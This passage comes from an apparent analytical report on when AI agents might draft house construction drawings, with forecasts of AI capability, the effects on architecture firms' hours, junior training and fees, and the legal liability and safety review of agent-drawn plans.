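The index also casts doubt on the calculation from METR's figures. The Center for AI Safety couldn't work out a time horizon from the index, because success didn't fall as the professional's hours rose. Agents couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. If architecture behaves like the rest of the index, the 120 hours in the first calculation are a poor guide to when agents will succeed. A complicated roof or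 a vague client might delay an agent's success far more than a large number of drawing sheets.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

#### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made ten predictions about what AI would do by the end of the year. She made two in each of five areas, one she thought about 80 per cent likely and a harder one she thought about 20 per cent likely. She scored them on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

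| Area | 80% prediction | In August | 20% prediction | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
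| Making games | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a story game as good as some of the best | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The result of the prediction about a mathematics paper was ambiguous, because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions but might not have been able to explain the results well enough to publish them. Cotra considered the prediction "beaten in spirit". Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected.

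A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Suppose the year ends with the short film made and the mathematics paper counted as a success, but no birthday party. Cotra would then have eight errors of 0.2 and two of 0.8:

(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16

Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. In her case, four of the five likely events and one of the five unlikely ones would have happened, exactly as her probabilities implied. Ten predictions are too few to prove skill, but they are a better record than most forecasters have published.

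Among these areas, progress was fastest in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, and slowest in logistics. Cotra expects weaknesses in reliability and judgement to do the most damage in a real project the size of a wedding. Drawing the sheets for the example house is partly like mathematics, because a program can check many of their dimensions and references. Dealing with the client, the engineer and the city for several months is more like organizing a wedding.

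Cotra also predicted METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. In November, METR's estimates on new tasks reached 27 hours, close to her original median. But the new tasks were harder than the old ones, so it is unclear whether the original forecast was right. A forecast that relies on a benchmark should therefore specify the benchmark's version.

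#### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario that leads to superhuman AI. In it, the agents of mid-2025 are unreliable personal assistants that few people use, while more specialised agents begin to change programming and research. This was broadly right. By April 2026 coding agents had become far more useful and popular, although agents still couldn't be trusted to organise a wedding.

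The scenario's forecasts looked too optimistic at first. In August 2025, one commenter in the thread that tdo started pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench, a programming test, was about 75 per cent, while the scenario expected 85 per cent by the end of that month. Another noted that the scenario's fastest curve put the 80 per cent time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

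The forecasters, who work together as the AI Futures Project, have moved their dates in both directions. When they published their scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. Kokotajlo later gave late 2029 as his median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought that date forward to mid-2028, partly because METR's revised trend was faster. In November the group calculated that AI was speeding up AI research more than the scenario had assumed, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

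Anyone who judged the scenario in August 2025 would have called it too fast, but by November 2026 the same person might have called it too slow. That change is a good reason to give wide ranges to forecasts based on a few months of data, including the log-odds line above.

### Current expectations and the reasons for them

#### The AI Futures Project

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. They mean an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, even if those researchers were the best in the world. Before the update, even the one with the earliest forecast gave this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

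Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further, so a trend line drawn from past results could underestimate future progress.

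Their methods give widely different dates. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. An extrapolation from staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November, which suggests that the model was wrong about something, though they could not establish what.

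The public can't check the key evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Separately, METR (2026) judged from tests in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

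#### Company leaders

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away (between late 2028 and late 2029), according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which quotes The Verge. This is consistent with earlier forecasts. In April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

OpenAI has set itself narrower, measurable goals. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its target of an automated "research intern" by that month and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI bases this on its agents' growing success at complex tasks and on its researchers writing more code and running more experiments.

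The intern can carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks when they had no human help. A forecast therefore depends heavily on how much human help it assumes. These companies also sell the agents and raise money on the agents' prospects, so their forecasts deserve less weight than their measurements.

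#### The case for slower progress

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. At 80 per cent success, the horizon implied by benchmark scores was 33 times the one measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the one measured inside Google. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes and grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

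The 12-minute figure probably exaggerates the gap. As Naam discusses, some real tasks may be impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing data. If 15 per cent of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, which it could do only if the tasks were very short. At 50 per cent success the gap is closer to tenfold, which delays a forecast by a year but doesn't change its direction. Naam's finding on growth is a more serious challenge, but it rests on a few months of data from OpenAI.

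Another argument is that the recent pace can't last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes the acceleration to a rapid increase in training by trial and error. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The analysis put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues found the same rate in November, so growth had not yet slowed.

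Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and warns that progress may have sped up less in other work. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is some evidence against this, and against Marcus's similar argument.

Even the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could weaken. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research much sooner but is less sure that progress would then accelerate. A shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back research however many AI researchers there are. Davidson argues that the doubling of Anthropic's pace rules out the strictest version of this view, but that a shortage could still start to matter later.

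### Capability, availability and adoption

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. A client also needs an agent to be on sale, and architects and cities to be willing to use its work.

AI developers usually start selling a new capability soon after a model has it. METR recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, so the model existed at least 47 days before Anthropic announced it on 9 November. A government can lengthen this delay, as the United States did by restricting access to Fable 5. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause before they build a superhuman AI researcher, and a pause could delay drafting agents too.

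Adoption takes longer and is harder to predict. Cotra thought agents seemed to have every skill needed to organise a birthday party, yet she could find no clear case of one doing so. Perhaps nobody had published an example, or perhaps the setup and computing cost more than parents would pay. An architecture firm might likewise have a capable agent for a year before it changes how it produces drawings.

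### A probability for the example house

The two extrapolations give dates between May 2027 and April 2029. The Remote Labor Index deserves more weight, because its projects include architecture and its judges are people. But it doesn't show how well agents handle a client's unstated wishes, and trouble with those could hold agents back even after their drawings are good enough.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's range supports higher odds. If AI has a 35 to 65 per cent chance of surpassing top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, the chance that it can design one small house by then must be at least as high. A forecaster who gives some weight to both this view and Naam's might arrive at the following estimates.

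| Event | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent passes the test with an architect's sketch and two rounds of redlines | 85% | 95% |
| An agent passes the test as defined, without an architect | 45% | 75% |
| Agents draft most of the permit sets for new houses in a mid-sized American city | 5% | 20% |

These are judgements, and another careful reader of the same evidence could differ by 20 points on the middle row. The adoption row has the least evidence, because none of the trends above measures what architects and cities do.

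The first useful check comes in February 2027, well before the deadline. If the log-odds line holds, the best rate on the Remote Labor Index will be about 61 per cent by then. A human-graded result near that would be a reason to raise the 45 per cent estimate, and a best rate still below 50 per cent would be a reason to lower it.

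## Effects on prices, jobs and training in design work

Besides drawing the example house, an architect visits the plot, talks to the client about the missing hall, agrees the beams with an engineer and answers the builder's questions. An agent that drew every sheet perfectly would take over only one of these tasks. The effect on a firm depends on how much of its time goes into drafting, how much checking the agent's drawings need, and what the firm does with the hours it saves.

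Brand and Burnham make the same distinction between tasks and jobs. They expect scores on tests such as the Remote Labor Index to rise along with AI's practical usefulness, but argue that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could replace a whole profession, because each test project is well defined and self-contained. According to Common Edge's *Architecture's Awkward Embrace of Artificial Intelligence*, Cove, an Atlanta architecture firm that writes its own AI software, counted roughly 87 steps between the concept and the construction drawings of a five-storey apartment building. The firm sorted them into steps for computers and steps for people.

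### How many hours a firm would save

Suppose drafting takes 40 per cent of a firm's hours. Agents make it ten times faster, and reviewing their drawings takes a quarter of the old drafting time. Of every 100 hours the firm used to work, it now needs:

60 (other work) + 4 (drafting) + 10 (review) = 74

Total hours fall by 26 per cent, even though drafting itself is ten times faster. In general:

saving = d × (1 − 1/s − r)

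Here d is drafting's share of the firm's hours, s is how many times faster drafting becomes, and r is the review time as a share of the old drafting time. The 40 per cent is an assumption, so the table also gives a lower and a higher share. All the figures assume a tenfold speed-up.

| Review time, as a share of old drafting time | Drafting is 20% of hours | Drafting is 40% | Drafting is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
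| None | 18% | 36% | 54% |
| 10% | 16% | 32% | 48% |
| 25% | 13% | 26% | 39% |
| 50% | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| 75% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A firm gains more from drawings it can check quickly than from drawings it gets sooner. Halving the review time would raise the 26 per cent saving to 31 per cent, while having agents draft instantly would raise it only to 30 per cent.

Tenfold is also a generous assumption. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot programming experiment in which people were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours of their own working time to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the 1.8-fold figure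 counts all the time people spent, including any checking. If agents cut combined human drafting and review time by the same proportion, the firm in the example would save 18 per cent of its hours.

The total also doesn't show who loses the work. Suppose the firm has ten people, four juniors who only draft and six seniors who do everything else. After the change, the remaining drafting is enough for 0.4 of a junior, while the seniors' work grows from six posts to seven because they review the agents' drawings. Junior work falls by 90 per cent and senior work rises by 17 per cent.

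### What an accepted project costs

The Remote Labor Index allows a rough comparison of prices between freelancers and AI agents. The freelancers' work cost an average of $633 per project, according to Mazeika and colleagues, but half the projects cost $200 or less. The spending caps in the mid-2026 tests make the agents look cheap by comparison, but only if failed attempts are left out.

| Model | Spending cap | Projects accepted | Cap divided by acceptance rate |
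|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $949 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, if it had the same cap as Fable 5 | $150 | 41.3% | $363 |

The true costs were lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the caps high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them. Even so, the last column is a useful guide to when an agent is worth trying. If a client tries Fable 5.2 first and hires a freelancer only when it fails, a $633 project costs on average:

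$150 + 0.587 × $633 = about $522

That saves the client 18 per cent. For a $200 project the same approach costs $267, so hiring the freelancer straight away is cheaper. Trying the agent first saves money only if the freelancer would charge more than $363, assuming the agent is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects.

Someone also has to decide whether the work is acceptable. If that takes a professional an hour per attempt, at $50 an hour, the break-even price rises from $363 to $484. A client who can't judge the work risks paying a builder to correct a mistake that nobody noticed on the drawings.

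Mazeika and colleagues measure savings by what they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of completing all the projects if a client uses the cheapest successful method for each. When an agent fails, the measure counts the freelancer's price and leaves out the cost of the failed attempt. If a freelancer charges $200 for each of two projects, and an agent spends $50 on each but completes only one, the measure gives a total cost of $250, a saving of 37.5 per cent. But a client who doesn't know in advance which attempt will fail pays for both and spends $300, a saving of 25 per cent.

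Freelance prices are a poor guide to an architecture firm's fees, though. The index's averages come to about $22 an hour. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, a set of drawings that takes 120 hours would cost $12,000. If review took a quarter of that time, it would cost $3,000, or 20 times Fable 5's cap. A firm would therefore spend much less on the agent than on having someone check its work.

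### What architects use AI for

British practices have adopted AI quickly. RIBA (2025) reported that the share using it had risen from 41 to 59 per cent in a year, and CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026), which carries RIBA's announcement, puts the 2026 figure at 74 per cent. The announcement gives no sample size, and in one place it describes these practices as using AI on most projects. Croft and Benz (2026), in *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence*, describe them as using it "at least occasionally". Their description is more plausible, because even the 90 per cent figure for practices with 50 or more staff refers to use on at least some projects. Among small practices, which are the most likely to design a single house, 63 per cent use AI.

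Most of that use has little to do with construction drawings. The first column below comes from Croft and Benz, and the second is 74 per cent of the first.

| Use | Share of practices with AI | Share of all practices |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of early designs | 56% | 41% |
| Checking standards and regulations | 40% | 30% |
| Managing the practice | 32% | 24% |
| Writing specifications or technical design | 24% | 18% |

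RIBA published these results in July 2026, before any model in Gallagher's test could draw a usable construction set, so they describe a profession that used AI mainly for pictures and text. Of those using AI, 73 per cent said it had made them more productive, but only 17 per cent of respondents thought their designs were better. Architects may have overestimated their own productivity, and the survey did not time anyone's work.

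American figures are older and look much lower. *The Architect's Journey to Specification* (Mentz and Russo, 2024) presents the AIA's 2024 survey. Only 6 per cent of architects used AI regularly, although 53 per cent had experimented with it, as Caroline Raffetto reports for a construction trade site. Among firms, 8 per cent had adopted it and another 20 per cent were in the process of doing so. The gap between 6 and 53 per cent shows how much the wording of the question matters, so the AIA's 6 per cent and RIBA's 41 per cent for the same year don't prove that Americans were far behind.

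More recent surveys cover the wider building industry. Unanet (2026), which sells software to architecture, engineering and construction firms, surveyed about 300 American leaders in those fields and found that 75 per cent of firms used AI, up about 20 points in a year. RICS's *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 3,100 surveyors and other professionals, and points out that AI now comes built into software they use every day. A firm can therefore come to count as an AI user through a software update, without changing how it works.

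### Billings and employment

American architects have been short of work for four years. The AIA's billings index, based on a monthly survey of firms, stood at 44.9 in October 2026. A score below 50 means more firms report falling billings than rising ones. McBride (2026), in *Architecture firm billings continued to decline in October*, reports that billings declined in 48 of the last 49 months.

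AI can't have started this slump, because the 49 months began in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released at the end of that November. The differences between kinds of building also point to a shortage of projects. In October 2026, firms that design commercial and industrial buildings scored 51.0, while those that design apartment blocks scored 42.7. If AI were reducing the hours that firms bill, there is no obvious reason why work on offices and factories would be less affected. Clients were also making more enquiries but signing less valuable contracts, which suggests that they want to build but don't have the budget.

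Builders report similar trouble. *Construction’s latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work* (Obando, 2026) attributes their pessimism to high construction costs and weak demand for anything except data centres. The AIA's index mainly predicts construction of commercial buildings and apartment blocks, so it is of little use for detached houses. *Architecture firm billings slump deepens* (McBride, 2026) reports that the smallest firms, with annual billings under $250,000, had 3.8 months of work waiting at the end of September, up from 3.1 in March.

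Employment figures don't show a clear effect of AI either. Staff numbers at American architecture and engineering firms grew by 1.2 per cent in 2025, more slowly than before, according to ForConstructionPros' *Deltek Report Finds Labor and AI Challenges Reshaping A&E Industry*. In Britain, RIBA found no clear evidence that AI had caused staff cuts across the sector.

Sweden shows how the two causes could combine. Housebuilding there fell by more than half after the 2021 boom, and architecture firms cut many jobs. Realtid's *Byggkrisen tog arkitekternas jobb* (2026) suggests that AI could let the firms grow again without rehiring. In 2025 their turnover fell by 4 per cent and their staff by 3 per cent, while their profit margin rose from 4 to 5.2 per cent. Turnover per employee fell by about 1 per cent, so despite the higher margin there is no sign in these figures that AI had raised output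 per person.

If building recovers and billings rise for a year or two, but firms still don't hire juniors, AI will be a much more convincing explanation for the lack of hiring than it is now.

### Fewer architects or more design

In RIBA's 2026 survey, 59 per cent of respondents believed that AI would reduce staff across the profession. The hours calculation supports this expectation, since a firm that saves 26 per cent of its hours needs only 74 per cent of its staff for the same projects.

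The firm could instead keep everyone and take on more work, but it would need 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as many projects to fill the hours it saved. More than a third of American architects are over 60, according to AIA's *The next generation of architects is entering a profession in flux* (2026), so the profession could shrink considerably through retirement without firms dismissing anyone, although new graduates would still struggle to find jobs.

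Price will partly determine whether 35 per cent more projects appear. Suppose the architect's fee is 10 per cent of the cost of building the example house, and competition forces the firm to pass on its whole saving. The fee then falls by 26 per cent, but this saves the client only 2.6 per cent of the building cost. Such a small discount won't persuade many more people to build. Cheaper design is more likely to attract people who now extend or renovate a home without an architect, because the fee may decide whether they hire one.

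Speed may be worth more to large clients than a lower fee. Patrick Chopson, a co-founder of Cove, told Common Edge that on a $50 million or $100 million project, the cost of holding the land during design is far larger than the architect's fee. An architect who finishes a month or two earlier could save the client more than the whole fee. But the futurist Eric Cesal argues that contractors can't build any faster, so quicker drawings may just wait in a queue.

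Firms that charge by the hour earn less when work takes less time. At $100 an hour, a job that drops from 100 hours to 74 brings in $7,400 instead of $10,000. With a fixed fee, the firm would still earn $10,000, at least until a competitor offered a lower fee. Cesal calls selling hours a "terminal" business model, and he and others want architects to charge for the financial value of a good design. Architects have heard this advice for years without following it, but a large fall in drafting hours would give them a stronger reason to.

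Clients might also bypass architects. In RIBA's survey, 55 per cent of respondents thought AI would enable people without sufficient qualifications to design buildings. Common Edge describes a scenario in which developers automate design themselves and keep only a few people to stamp the drawings. The law limits how far this can go, but a developer who builds the same apartment block many times has an incentive to try.

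In *If AI can do most of what we think an architect does*, the architect Piers Taylor (2026) argues that architects have confused producing drawings and images with architectural intelligence. He thinks the profession should stop defending its hold on drawings, and that protecting whatever machines can't yet do is the wrong response. The client for the example house would then be paying mainly for someone to notice the missing hall and deal with the city and the builder. This work is valuable but takes fewer hours than drawing, and a client may not realise they need it until something goes wrong.

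A drop in junior posts seems the most likely of these outcomes in the next few years, because it requires only that firms use agents for work they already have. The more hopeful outcomes require new clients or a new way of charging.

### What happened to programmers

Programmers began working with capable agents earlier than architects did, so their job market is an early guide. Fortune's *AI is creating a two-speed jobs market in the UK, Indeed says* (2026) reports figures from the job site Indeed showing that advertisements for software developers in Britain rose by 14 per cent between January 2025 and summer 2026, while vacancies overall fell by about 10 per cent. Software development had lost many jobs since 2022, so the rise started from a low level.

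Much of the increase was in senior posts and in those directly linked to AI. This resembles the ten-person firm, where senior work grew and junior work almost disappeared. It is also consistent with experienced programmers directing agents and checking their code. But job advertisements don't show who reviews the code, and employers may prefer experienced people for other reasons when money is tight. OpenAI's own agents often fail without human help, which is better evidence that people are still needed.

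Architects can't count on the same recovery in demand. When programming becomes cheaper, a company can commission software that it would never have paid for before, but a house still needs a plot and a builder even if its design is cheaper. Mistakes in buildings are also harder to undo. A programmer can run a test in seconds and correct a fault after release, while an architect may discover an error in a foundation drawing only after the concrete has set. Review is therefore likely to take a larger share of the time in architecture than in programming, which would protect some senior jobs but reduce the savings.

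### How juniors learn to review

The people who check an agent's drawings learned how by making drawings themselves. A junior draws the sill of a garden door, a senior marks in red where rain would get in, and the junior corrects it. After enough corrections, the junior can spot such faults in other people's drawings. In Gallagher's test, the redlines went to an AI model instead. The drawings improved, but no junior learned from correcting them.

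Many staff in British practices are early in their careers. Architectural assistants, technologists and apprentices form the largest group, which RIBA takes as a sign of how much practices rely on their technical skills. In RIBA's 2026 survey, 61 per cent of respondents expected AI to make it harder for people early in their careers to gain skills and experience. RIBA's president, Chris Williamson, also expects AI to affect entry-level posts most, according to Workplace Insight's *UK architects arrive at AI ‘tipping point’*.

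AI worsens a shortage of training that American architecture graduates already faced for other reasons. The AIA's article describes firms that have fewer projects, and so less money to hire young architects and less time to mentor them. Architecture graduates also have one of the highest unemployment rates of any American degree subject, according to an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

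The ten-person firm shows how the shortage would develop. Suppose a junior needs eight years to become a reliable reviewer, and a senior then works for 30. With seven seniors, the firm has to replace one about every four years. Its four juniors used to supply one new senior every two years, which was enough even if half of them quit. If the firm had only enough drafting work for 0.4 of a junior, it would produce one new senior every 20 years.

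To keep training enough people, even if none of them left, the firm would need 1.9 juniors, which is 1.5 more than it has drafting work for. It would then have 8.9 staff instead of 7.4, and its saving would fall from 26 per cent to about 11 per cent. The extra juniors would do some useful work, so the actual cost would be lower. But a firm can avoid the cost by hiring seniors trained by other firms. If most firms did this, they would run short of reviewers in ten or twenty years, unless agents had become good enough to need far less review.

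Some architects welcome the change. Chopson would like to eliminate entry-level "grunt work" so that young architects spend their time on design and on how a building fits together. Firms in the AIA's article say something similar, although they don't expect juniors' hours to fall much. But people learn how a building fits together partly by drawing bathroom details.

A firm could use agents and still train its juniors. It could have a junior draw a sill before seeing the agent's version, then explain the differences to a senior. It could also plant errors in finished drawings, as Mankodiya and colleagues did to test AI models, and count how many the junior finds. The count would at least show whether people who mostly review drawings learn to catch the faults that matter. Both exercises take up senior staff's time, so they are easiest to afford in a firm that has not cut its fees by the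 full amount it saved by using agents.

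## Safety and legal responsibility when an agent draws the plans

Most drafting mistakes only cost money, but a few can injure people. Suppose the client of the example house sees the finished drawings and asks for a garden door 3.6 metres wide instead of 1.8. The agent changes the door on every sheet and lengthens the beam above it, which carries part of the roof, but keeps the beam's old depth and thickness.

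For a beam under an even load, bending stress grows with the square of the span, and sag with its fourth power. Doubling the span therefore multiplies the stress by 4 and the sag by 16. The starting values in the table are invented but realistic for a timber beam.

| | Door 1.8 m wide | Door 3.6 m wide | Limit for the wider door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending stress, as a share of the permitted stress | 35% | 140% | 100% |
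| Sag | 1 mm | 16 mm | 10 mm (span / 360) |

Permitted stresses include a safety margin, so the beam would probably hold when the builders removed the props. It might bend enough to jam the door, then break some years later under heavy snow.

### Who could catch the beam

| Stage | Who could catch it | How | Cost of correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The agent, or a program it runs | Repeat the calculation with the new span | Minutes |
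| Office review | The architect | Notice that the opening doubled and the beam's size didn't | One redline |
| Structural design | The engineer, if the house has one | Size the beam from the loads | An hour or two |
| Permit review | The city's reviewer | Compare the beam with the calculations or the code's span tables | Another round of review, often a month or more |
| Framing | The carpenter | Recognise that the beam is thin for such an opening | A new beam and a few days' delay |
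| Inspection | The city's inspector | Question the approved drawing | Propping the roof and replacing the beam |
| Use | The family | Notice a sticking door or a cracked ceiling | The same, with finished walls to open and repair |

An undersized beam is easier to catch before the city approves the drawings, when people can compare it with the load it has to carry. After that, the builder and the inspector mainly check that the house matches the drawings, which show the same undersized beam.

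A neat drawing makes this worse, because an agent can draw a guessed beam with the same crisp lines, label and detail reference as a calculated one. A junior who is unsure about a beam may leave its size blank or pencil in a question, and a crude sheet makes a reviewer suspicious of everything on it. The attractive bathroom picture that GPT-5.5 delivered without a sound 3D model was misleading in the same way. A firm can make some of these guesses visible by having the agent list each opening with its beam and supporting calculation, and print "not calculated" on the sheet where the calculation is missing.

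### Responsible control and the architect's seal

American states license architects, who certify drawings by putting a seal on them. In Alabama, architects can seal drawings that they prepared themselves or that other people prepared under their responsible control (*Ala. Admin. Code r. 100-X-7-.05*). They can also seal some drawings by other registered architects after reviewing them and fitting them into the project.

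Responsible control means that the architect directed the work and understood it in detail while it was being prepared. Under the model law of the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), on which many states base their own laws, reviewing or correcting other people's finished drawings is generally not enough.

An agent is not a person, so the most natural reading of such rules is that its drawings count as the architect's own work, made with a tool. The architect then has to know the drawings as well as if they had drawn every line themselves. Gallagher came fairly close to this in the test, having drawn the sketches, chosen the reference set and marked up two drafts. An architect who passed a few sentences from a client to an agent and sealed whatever came back would not have controlled the work.

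#### Houses that need no architect

The example house may not need a professional's seal. New York's Education Law doesn't require a licensed professional for houses of up to 1,500 square feet, and this one is about 1,290. California's Business and Professions Code exempts wood-framed single-family houses of up to two storeys and a basement. A client in either state could draw the house with an agent and apply for the permit without an architect, so the city's reviewer might be the first trained person to look at the beam.

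Under California's exemption, if part of a house departs from the code's conventional framing rules, the building official must require a licensed architect or engineer for that part. A wide opening under a roof can fall outside those rules, but this safeguard works only if someone at the city notices.

The city's approval doesn't make the beam legal either, because a permit issued under the International Residential Code doesn't authorise any breach of it. Automated checks offer little help with this error, since the tool Los Angeles County is trying can't yet check structural plans.

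#### The British position

British law protects the title "architect" but not the work, so anyone may design a house, with or without an agent, as long as they don't call themselves an architect. Registered architects must follow a code of conduct, which the law requires the Architects Registration Board (ARB) to publish (ARB, *Consultation on draft guidance for the Architects Code of Conduct*, 2026). The current code took effect on 1 September 2025 and replaced one from 2017 (Croft and Anwar, *New ARB Code*, 2025). In July 2026 the ARB considered five guidance notes to accompany it, on building safety, sustainability, leadership, mentoring, and equality and inclusion, but none specifically about AI.

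Since October 2023, England's building regulations have required people who design buildings professionally to be competent and to plan their work so that the building complies with the regulations. A design firm that uses an agent has these duties whether or not it employs an architect.

### Negligence and insurance

If the beam fails and the family sues the architect, a court will usually ask whether the architect worked with the skill and care of a competent architect in similar circumstances. This standard of care doesn't require perfect drawings, so an agent's mistake isn't automatically negligence. But the architect can't escape responsibility by blaming the agent. Almost any competent architect would have had the beam recalculated after the opening doubled in width, so one who didn't would probably fall short of the standard.

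The standard of care can also rise as practice changes. If most firms start using a program to recalculate every beam after each revision, a firm that skips this step will find the omission hard to defend.

Architects carry professional liability insurance, which usually covers claims made while the policy is in force, even if the architect drew the plans years earlier. They therefore need cover long after a house is finished. California allows claims over hidden defects for up to ten years after completion, and England's Defective Premises Act allows 15 years for newer homes. A firm that uses agents should check whether its policy excludes AI-assisted work. It should also avoid promising clients error-free drawings, because policies often exclude guarantees that go beyond the normal standard of care.

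A client who used an agent without an architect would have no architect's insurance to claim on. They could sue the builder, or try to sue the AI company, but software companies' terms usually limit what a customer can recover.

### What boards and professional bodies have said about AI

Regulators began discussing AI before agents could draw a usable set of drawings. About 150 members of American licensing boards took part in an NCARB workshop on the subject in June 2024. After the workshop, NCARB took the position that architects who use AI must stay in responsible control and remain accountable for what they seal (Building Enclosure, *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*). It also promised to reconsider what responsible control should involve. AI was still on the agenda when the California Architects Board (2026) scheduled an update from NCARB for its February meeting.

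The engineers' boards give more practical instructions. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) holds the professional fully responsible however much AI contributed, according to its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The professional must also understand the data that went into the AI model and keep records of its inputs and outputs. For the garden door, those records would include the span, loads, beam size and calculation for each revision. A transcript of several hundred agent steps would contain all this, but an investigator would need a much shorter record.

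Some of this guidance is not binding. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) relays a position statement from the national council of engineering boards but notes that Idaho has not adopted it into law or rule.

Mississippi has gone further by barring architects from delegating critical decision-making to AI or other automated systems, according to the Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *New Architect Rules Effective June 8, 2026* (2026). The board's summary doesn't define a critical decision, though choosing the size of a roof beam would surely be one. A strict reading might stop an architect from letting a program choose the beam, even if its calculations were reliable. A looser reading would require only that the architect understand the result and decide whether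 to accept it, which is how engineers already use structural software.

The Mississippi rule also covers drafts. An unsealed drawing with an architect's title block must carry a disclaimer if the architect didn't prepare the drawing or control its preparation. An agent that copies a firm's standard sheet would put the title block on every draft, so the firm should have the agent add the disclaimer too.

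The professional associations are more enthusiastic. The AIA's *Artificial Intelligence and the Architectural Profession* (2026) encourages members to explore AI and mentions greater building safety among its possible benefits, while calling for "responsible oversight" of the ethical and legal problems. In later guidance, the AIA expects the architect to remain the professional of record. Canada's national architecture institute, RAIC, also says that AI doesn't replace architects' duty of care or their accountability for work they supervise.

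These statements agree on who is responsible when a drawing is wrong, but they don't specify how much time an architect must spend on a set before sealing it. That time affects whether anyone finds the beam.

### Whether a signature keeps people safe

The case for requiring a signature is that it gives one trained person a strong reason to check the drawings. An architect who seals a dangerous drawing can lose their licence and face a lawsuit, so they have reason to refuse when a client or employer is in a hurry. A language model faces no comparable penalty. In the experiment described earlier, most of the structural designs that a language model accepted broke the code limits.

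The opposing argument is that people approve what they don't have time to check, especially when a machine is usually right. Research on automated advice gives it considerable support.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that pointed out important events. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, while those without it responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. Both groups could see the gauges, so the students with the aid had evidently stopped watching them as closely. An architect who relies on an agent's list of changed items could miss the beam in the same way, because the beam's depth didn't change and so isn't on the list.

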